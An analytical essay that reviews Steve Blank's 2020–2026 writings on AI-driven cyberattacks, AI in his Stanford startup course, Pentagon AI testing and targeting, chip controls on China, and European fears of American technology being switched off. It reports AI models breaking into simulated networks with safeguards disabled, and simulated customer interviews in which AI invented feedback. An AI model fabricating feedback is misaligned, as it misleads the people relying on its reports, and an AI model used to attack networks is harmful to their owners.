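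Blank also listed what AI could not do, though he wrote that some of these problems might be solved within a decade. Much of the list is now out of date. He wrote that AI could not think creatively, was bad at strategy unless it could copy earlier examples, and could not apply what it learned in one field to another. By late 2026, models were planning and carrying out long attacks on computer networks they had never seen, and his own students were using the same model for research, programming and design. His criticism that AI judges its own uncertainty badly has held up better. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Blank later told Business Insider that people would need better ways to check how language models reach their answers.

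### The Mythos essay

In April 2026, Blank wrote about cyberattacks in *Anthropic Mythos*. Anthropic's new model, Mythos, had found thousands of software flaws, including zero-day vulnerabilities, which are unknown to the people who could fix them. Blank argued that this gave attackers the advantage for now. He compared it with Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks of American intelligence secrets. Agencies could recover from that single shock by tightening secrecy, but AI keeps improving, so a defender who responds once will fall behind again.

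Intelligence agencies keep some zero-days secret so they can use them to get into foreign systems. When a company runs a model like Mythos over its own code, it may find and patch a flaw that an agency has relied on for years, and the agency loses that source. Blank expected every service to start looking for replacements with its own AI. He also claimed that some of what Mythos found had been the work of nation-states over decades, but he gave no example, and a flaw in a program is not evidence that a spy was using it.

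Small organizations were exposed because nobody would patch their systems. Anthropic had given large companies early access to Mythos so that they could repair important software, but a county water utility or a regional hospital may run old programs and have no staff to update them. Blank thought attackers would soon need no expertise to break in. Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, also expected cheap zero-day attacks by people whose tools far exceeded their skills. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, thought defenders would probably win eventually, especially with phones and browsers, which are easy to patch. For cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems, they expected perhaps a few years of constant hacks.

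Blank proposed three remedies:

1. Measure the gap: run exercises in which one team attacks and another defends, and compare the number of new flaws with the defenders' ability to deal with them. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos*, the original version of the essay, adds that a small team could build this in six months.
2. Measure response time: for each important system, record how long a change takes from the discovery of a problem to a working fix, and treat every organizational delay as a defect to remove.
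3. Specify speed: require a security product to close gaps at least as fast as attackers open them, instead of listing its features.

The second is the most practical, since any organization can start timing itself, though none of the three would pay for a technician at the water utility. The third depends on the first, because a buyer can't write the attackers' rate of improvement into a contract until somebody has measured it. Blank had also warned the Pentagon against speeding up the wrong things, which a contract that specified only speed would encourage.

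### Eight times and sixty-four times

Blank ends the essay by calculating that a response that would be adequate today will be eight times too slow in a year and 64 times too slow in two. This assumes that something doubles every four months, which gives three doublings in one year (2 × 2 × 2 = 8) and six in two years (64).

Blank names no source for the four-month rate. Earlier in the essay he uses it to describe the growing lead of whichever side adopts AI faster, and at the end to describe how far an unchanged response falls behind. Even if attackers' abilities double every four months, the gap grows eightfold in a year only if defenders don't improve. It grows about 2.8 times if defenders double their own abilities every eight months, and it doesn't grow if they keep pace. Defenders can also use the same models as attackers, since somebody can fix a flaw that Mythos finds. A trend in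 what AI can do therefore can't replace a measurement of the gap, which Blank's first remedy was supposed to provide.

Blank's forecast about attackers' abilities looks accurate so far. In April 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos could beat a small, weakly defended network. In December, the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described attacks on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and the quickest run cost about $50 in computing. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's cyber security center told organizations to reassess their resilience.

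Blank predicted that amateurs would have nation-state tools within a few months, and certainly within a year. The models now have the skill, but the test doesn't show that amateurs can use it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The safeguards matter most, because someone using the public version would have to get around them, but they offer less protection if a similar model appears without any. An article in War on the Rocks cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, and its author thought even that was optimistic.

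The test doesn't measure actual damage, which also depends on how quickly people fix the flaws that AI finds. In *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an industry veteran said in April that the real problem was fixing flaws, not finding them. The War on the Rocks article similarly argues that the usual quarterly patches were already too slow, and that Mythos finds thousands of flaws in weeks. It says defensive AI is unlikely to close the gap soon, but notes that cybersecurity scholars have warned against overstating the gap.

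If repairs are that slow, small utilities and hospitals would stay exposed, as Blank expected. But intelligence agencies would also keep some of the exploits he expected them to lose, because an exploit keeps working until somebody installs the patch.

### How AI changed Blank's own method

AI also disrupted the method Blank had spent 15 years teaching. In *Your Startup Is Probably Dead On Arrival* (March 2026), he told founders that any business plan more than two years old was probably obsolete. His example was a founder he had backed six years earlier, who had kept working on autonomous vehicles while the war in Ukraine produced dozens of better-funded competitors, and had not noticed that the military now wanted such products. Blank added that a team could now build an MVP in days or hours, so having one no longer proved that the team was competent.

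A few weeks later, Blank was himself taken in by products that looked finished, which all eight teams demonstrated on the first day of his spring Lean LaunchPad class at Stanford. The instructors were "giddy", he wrote afterwards, and expected amazing results. Blank (2026) reports in *AI and Teaching* that by the third week the teams could produce more than they could test, and had started to treat the product itself as the truth.

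Blank described what went wrong in a series of posts after the summer. People who saw a polished product reacted to it instead of explaining their own problems, and the students collected compliments. The students also let AI summarize their interviews and then couldn't defend their assumptions. Earlier teams had typically changed course three or four times, but these teams did so late or not at all, although changing the product had never been cheaper. Blank also tried having students interview simulated customers and compare the answers with those of real people. *The Man Who Disrupted Entrepreneurship Education Says AI Just Disrupted Him* (Ethier, 2026) reports that about half of the simulated interviews contained invented feedback.

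So Blank dropped the MVP from the course. Students will still arrive with something AI has built, which he now calls an "initial untested product", but during the first four weeks they may show customers only a piece of it, to test one stated hypothesis. They may use simulated interviews if they check them against live ones. After four weeks, each team must show evidence that it should proceed or else change direction. It then spends the rest of the course looking for a "design partner", a customer willing to commit staff time and data to the product. Any member of a team should be able to explain the customer and the evidence without opening a laptop. Blank and his colleagues have drafted a similar revision of Hacking for Defense.

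These claims rest on teachers' observations, with no control group. Blank compared the 2026 teams with his memory of earlier ones, and he admits that the instructors were too impressed to step in soon enough. It is also unclear which class was the first in which every team used AI and built working MVPs in hours. Blank wrote this of the 2026 class, but he had used the same words about the previous year's class in *Lean Launchpad at Stanford* (Blank, 2025). If both classes did this, AI alone can't explain why 2026 went so badly, though better tools might.

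The new design is still worth trying because it gives more weight to stated hypotheses, the part of Blank's method that the Italian and British trials supported. He calls the syllabus a hypothesis too and plans to report on it after next spring. He could learn more by letting half the teams build from the first day and making the others wait. He should also find a better measure than the number of interviews, since he now says that students pad it.

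### Speed and safeguards

Blank did not apply this lesson to military AI. In the primer he warned that late adopters "fall by the wayside", and in the Mythos essay he wrote that the side that puts AI into working systems faster has the advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* makes a more detailed case for speed, arguing that a Pentagon with a shrinking workforce could end up with too few people to work as it does now and no AI tools to help it work differently.

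Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers had to go, but they object that the Pentagon removed them without building any way to check what it was deploying. Secretary Hegseth cut the staff of the independent test office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The unit responsible for AI assurance also lost staff. Congress authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance committee, and the Pentagon has missed its deadlines for all three. Chaudhry works on AI safety at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, so his concern is no surprise, but the Pentagon could dispute most of these claims if they were wrong.

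Maven's record is the most troubling part of their case. In 2024 tests by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts. It may be far better now, but no newer figures are public. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, Central Command used Claude and Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets. Intelligence officials have talked of reaching 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If a proper review takes ten minutes, about 167 people would have to be reviewing targets at every moment to keep up that rate.

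The "agree" step in Blank's decision cycle becomes a problem when a person approves whatever appears on the screen. Pentagon policy, as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*, requires that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and such approval meets that standard only on paper. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries running largely on automatic shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three crew members. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Patriot was a mature system with one narrow task, unlike a language model that changes every few months.

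The essays propose making security approval, which checks whether software endangers the network it runs on, provisional and continuous so that new models get through faster. They would keep capability testing, which checks whether software does what its seller promises, independent. These tests would compare each new version with human analysts, and Congress would fund some of them outside the Pentagon. This testing would slow some deployments, but it could also help adoption, because soldiers avoid tools they don't trust. Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* (2025) similarly argues that the military needs limits on AI for its own protection. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian systems, so weak standards may spread.

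Blank already accepts the principle for startups. In his new syllabus, he tells students to find out which actions a customer will let an AI take alone, and how reliable the AI must be before the customer will allow it. He calls for human intervention where mistakes are serious or irreversible, and counts evidence of safety as part of what makes a product succeed. But he doesn't apply these questions to weapons in the primer or the Mythos essay, where he treats reliability mainly as a technical limit or something an enemy can attack.

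He has even less to say about whether a company may limit what the military does with its AI. Anthropic wanted to keep Claude out of fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and in June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an end to contracts with companies that impose such limits. Kane and Chaudhry don't think private firms should set this policy, but they see a danger in choosing the least restrictive sellers while the Pentagon can't test what it buys. The dispute also complicates the argument Lynch made to Blank's students, since Anthropic's engineers did work with the military and the Pentagon rejected their limits. In his essay on Musk, Blank names Anthropic as a company that might one day cut off its customers, but he doesn't mention the dispute.

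## The essays on technology competition with China

Blank first wrote about China as a place to start companies, in a set of 2013 reports on its startup districts. By 2020 he was describing it as a rival that could cut the United States off from advanced chips, and in 2025 he wrote that it would probably take over American leadership in science. He also helps teach a Stanford policy course called Technology, Innovation and Great Power Competition. In 2025 he wrote that the instructors had built AI into the course because their students would use AI throughout their careers.

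### Chips, tools and Taiwan

Blank's clearest account of the chip industry is *The Semiconductor Ecosystem*, a tutorial from January 2022 (Blank, 2022). He explains that a company such as Apple or Nvidia designs a chip with software from one of three main vendors, and a factory, or fab, makes it in more than 1,000 steps. Five companies dominate the market for the machines that fabs use: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. One advanced ASML machine cost $150 million and a new fab about $20 billion, so most manufacturers stopped making the most advanced chips. Seventeen companies made them in 2001, but by 2022 Blank counted two, Samsung in South Korea and TSMC in Taiwan.

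Washington can restrict what a Taiwanese fab sells because the fab needs American tools. In spring 2020 the Commerce Department required foreign chipmakers that used American technology to get a license before supplying the Chinese company Huawei. In *The Coming Chip Wars*, Blank (2020) asked how China would respond. China used 61 percent of the world's chips and was already spending more than $100 billion on its own chip industry. If it saw the Huawei order as the start of a wider economic war, it might try to force TSMC to stop supplying American customers, who bought about 60 percent of TSMC's output.

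Blank compared control of advanced chipmaking to control of oil in the twentieth century. The comparison overstates how quickly a chip embargo works. A country without oil stops functioning, but a country cut off from new chips can keep using the ones it has, so the embargo mostly slows it down. His own tutorial also shows that no country controls the whole chip supply chain.

### What happened after 2020

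Blank's best forecast was that Washington would probably ban sales of chipmaking equipment to China next. He named three of the companies involved but gave no date. In October 2022, Washington imposed sweeping controls on advanced chips and the equipment to make them, a move that Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) compare to dropping an economic bomb.

He was also right that TSMC's planned Arizona plant would not produce chips until 2024. He dismissed the plant because its capacity would equal only 3 percent of TSMC's capacity in Taiwan (his wafer figures give about 2 percent). That was reasonable for a $12 billion project, but by 2025 TSMC had raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion.

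He predicted China's response less accurately. He thought an invasion extremely unlikely, but listed disinformation, a trade war with Taiwan, sabotage, and missile strikes on one TSMC fab a week until the company agreed to sell only to China. These were options rather than predictions, but he did write that China "would be forced to respond" if it lost access to advanced chips, and he expected it to put pressure on Taiwan. China instead restricted exports of materials that American manufacturers need, starting with gallium and germanium in 2023 and adding rare earths in 2025. These restrictions were less risky than attacking a fab, and China could reverse them.

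Blank also claimed that destroying every TSMC fab in Taiwan would be a net win for China, which had advanced foundries of its own. But elsewhere in the essay he called the quality of Chinese chips low and said that being unable to make the most advanced ones was China's "strategic Achilles Heel". China, the world's largest user of chips, would also have suffered badly from the loss of the fabs. One reader complained that Blank had left out America's allies. They mattered to the equipment controls because without Dutch and Japanese restrictions, which followed in 2023, China could have bought many of the machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron.

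His expectation that pressure would encourage China to build its own supply has proved more accurate. Another reader predicted that SMIC, China's largest foundry, would make 7-nanometer chips by the end of 2020. That was too early, but in 2023 Huawei sold a phone with such a chip, which SMIC had made without ASML's most advanced machines. The controls don't fully explain this progress, since China had already set up its main chip fund in 2014.

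American policy has also changed direction. Blank suggested in 2020 that Trump, in a second term and free of reelection worries, might reverse the Huawei order for a better trade deal. Trump's second term came four years later than Blank had in mind, and it brought a partial retreat on a different product. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 AI chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. Enforcement is uncertain too. Writing about Jensen Huang's resignation as head of Nvidia, Blank noted that Huang's successor would face questions from Congress and investigators about how many restricted chips had reached China.

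Chip controls also don't prevent a company from learning from a finished AI model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model with open weights, which means anyone can download and run it. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Blank wrote his chip essays before this, but distillation further weakens the oil comparison, because a company that lacks the chips to develop a model from scratch can get part of the benefit by training on the answers of someone else's.

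Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favors a restrained foreign policy, quoted the comparison as the view of "one commentator". Bong and Chhem (2023), in a paper for a Cambodian institute, cited Blank on American leverage over TSMC. These citations show that policy researchers read him, but not that officials acted on his essays. His essay can't have inspired the first bill to subsidize American chip factories, because senators introduced the bill on June 10, 2020, one day before War on the Rocks first published the essay as *The Chip Wars of the 21st Century*.

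### Federal money and university science

In *How the U.S. Became A Science Superpower*, Blank (2025) starts his argument about science in 1940 and compares two wartime science advisers. In Britain, Frederick Lindemann kept weapons research mainly in government laboratories. In the United States, Vannevar Bush thought such laboratories were slow and second-rate, and persuaded President Roosevelt to pay universities to do the work. Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development gave universities $9 billion in today's money between 1941 and 1945. Its staff had no formal requirements to follow, so they asked military liaison officers which problems mattered most, and divisions run by professors came up with solutions. Blank wants the Pentagon to work in a similar way now.

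He followed it with an essay on the system that grew out of the war. Nature published it on April 17, 2025 as *How the United States became a science superpower*, and he posted it on his blog in May as *How the United States Gave Up Being a Science Superpower*. Universities spent $108.8 billion on research in 2023, and federal agencies provided $59.7 billion of that. Since 1980 universities have been able to keep the patents from federally funded work, and they license them to companies. More than 1,100 science-based startups a year come out of this system. The agencies add about $4 billion in early grants, and venture capitalists then pay for growth. Blank puts the venture capitalists' contribution at $171 billion, but this is roughly all American venture investment that year, including startups with no connection to a laboratory.

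Blank thinks people understand the payment for overhead, such as buildings, safety compliance and data storage, less than any other part of the system. A university with a negotiated rate of 50 percent receives another $50,000 when one of its scientists receives $100,000 for research. In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health cut the rate to 15 percent, which would reduce that payment to $15,000. Blank warned that universities were already halting laboratory expansions and that China was recruiting American-trained scientists.

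In *No Science, No Startups*, published that October, Blank (2025) argued that private investors would not fill the gap, because venture funds need products within three to seven years and science can take decades to yield one. He predicted that as the supply of discoveries dried up, investment in companies based on new science would move to China or Europe.

"Gave up" looks premature so far. Courts blocked the 15 percent cap, and an appeals court upheld that decision in January 2026. Congress also rejected most of the deep cuts to research that Trump proposed for fiscal year 2026. Restored budgets may not bring back scientists who have already left, though. The forecast about investment is too vague to test, because Blank gave no date or measure, and his own account implies that the damage could take decades to appear.

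His history is suggestive, but it can't separate what universities contributed from other causes. Britain, as he acknowledges, was under bombardment and nearly bankrupt, while the United States had plenty of capital and a huge industrial base. In *Building and sustaining U.S. preeminence in science and technology*, written for the George W. Bush Institute, Clark also credits decisions American leaders made between 1944 and 1950. So policy probably mattered, but comparing two countries doesn't show which policy mattered most.

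In Nature, Blank described China's research funding as more centralized and bureaucratic than America's, and he blames Britain's decline partly on centralized control. If central control is a handicap, he needs to explain why China would take the lead. He could answer that a generously funded bureaucracy will beat a better system with no money, but that would mean the amount of money matters more than the university model he praises.

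The federal share of American research spending is also smaller than his essays might suggest. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the federal government paid for $159.8 billion of the $885.6 billion spent on research and development in 2022, or 18 percent. Blank would reply that companies mostly pay to develop products, while universities do about half of basic research. That is a good answer on startups, but it gives less support to his claim that science spending is "directly correlated" with national power. He offers historical examples for that claim but no data, and a correlation could arise simply because rich countries can afford both laboratories and weapons.

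### Whether China is winning a race

Some analysts think this way of measuring the competition makes China look stronger than it is. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that counts of papers, patents and leading companies exaggerate China's power because it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy. If he is right, the United States could stay ahead even if China made some scientific discoveries first, provided that American factories, hospitals and armed forces adopted new tools faster.

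Blank's essays on the Pentagon are partly consistent with Ding's argument, since his main complaint is that the military adopts technology too slowly. But they also suggest that a country can be slow to modernize its whole economy and still equip its armed forces well, and that China needs only a local advantage to threaten Taiwan. In 2020, Blank pointed to Scarborough Shoal, which China took from the Philippines in 2012, and to China's new bases in the Spratly Islands. He wrote that America did little but protest in both cases. A reader answered that American bombs could destroy the island bases within a day. That may be true, but bombing them would mean starting a war, and Blank's point was that Washington would hesitate.

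Another reader called the chip essay speculation and compared it to the "red-scare rhetoric" of the Reagan years. Blank had given some precedents, including China's economic pressure on South Korea over a missile defense system and on Australia over its call for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. He ended by doubting that Washington had thought through the consequences of its actions, and he put a negotiated return to normal first among China's likely goals. The 2020 essay is therefore less hawkish than its best-known line. It treats escalation by either side as the danger, and critics of the race framing share that worry.

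### Europe and the off switch

Blank spent part of autumn 2026 in London, where he heard officials react to the limits on Ukraine's use of Starshield. He concluded that allies would gradually replace American technology that somebody else could switch off, and that this might cost American companies "tens if not hundreds of billions" in revenue.

From October 14, terminals lost their connection when they moved faster than about 160 kilometers an hour, though SpaceX denied that there were limits. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that Ukraine's interceptor drones could no longer keep up with Russia's jet-powered attack drones. Ukraine's defense minister announced on October 24 that full service was back, according to *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (Blann and Morton, 2026). *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*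 (Zoria, 2026) reported that the cap had returned by November 12. Two weeks later, a senior Ukrainian officer said that it applied only over Russian-occupied territory. *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) adds that Ukraine had lost many strike drones and canceled some missions.

Who gave the order is less clear than Blank suggests. He wrote that it appeared to be the personal decision of a chief executive "acting unilaterally", and CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* also attributes the decision to Musk. But Banco and Slattery's *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) cites sources who attributed it to the White House. In the Wall Street Journal report that Blank relied on, some officials said Musk acted alone, while another source said he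 had first spoken to Trump, according to Meduza's *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine’s military Starlink service?* (2026). Both men denied responsibility. Blank thought the question of who decided hardly mattered to Europeans, and he is right about their sense of risk. But it matters for the remedy, because a law that stopped companies from cutting off allies would not stop a president from doing so.

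Blank was also late to take the risk seriously, since Europeans had already lost access to some leading American AI models in June. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, says the shutoff was brief but increased Europe's interest in having its own AI. In August, TechRadar's *75% of European businesses fear a US tech kill switch* reported that three in four companies feared a kill switch as much as a ransomware attack. According to Freedman (2026), in *Sovereignty for sale*, Musk had limited Ukraine's use of Starlink for attacks on Russian territory since 2022, and had later hurt Russia's forces by blocking their access too.

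The Starshield limits therefore strengthened an existing movement. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, told Fortune (2026) after the June shutdown that Europe couldn't keep relying on access a foreign government could end overnight. In November she called the speed cap "yet another example of a kill switch" (Wälde and Haeck, 2026, *‘Stop using US tech’*). There is less evidence of lost sales than of concern, and Blank set no deadline for his revenue forecast.

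Customers may also find ways to keep using American products. Ana Paula Assis of IBM told Fortune (2026) that systems cut off from outside networks are safe from interference, and warned that shutting out foreign technology can make a country less competitive. She was defending her employer's business, but isolation could plausibly protect office software or a database. It can't protect access to a satellite network that somebody else operates, and Blank concedes that AI won't help Europe copy cheap access to space, so the service that prompted his essay is among the hardest to replace.

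His forecast is most plausible for software. Europeans could copy American programs using open-weight models, which nobody else can switch off once they have downloaded them. But some of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Blank has been writing about America's competition with China since 2020, but he doesn't discuss how it would be affected if America's allies came to depend on Chinese models.
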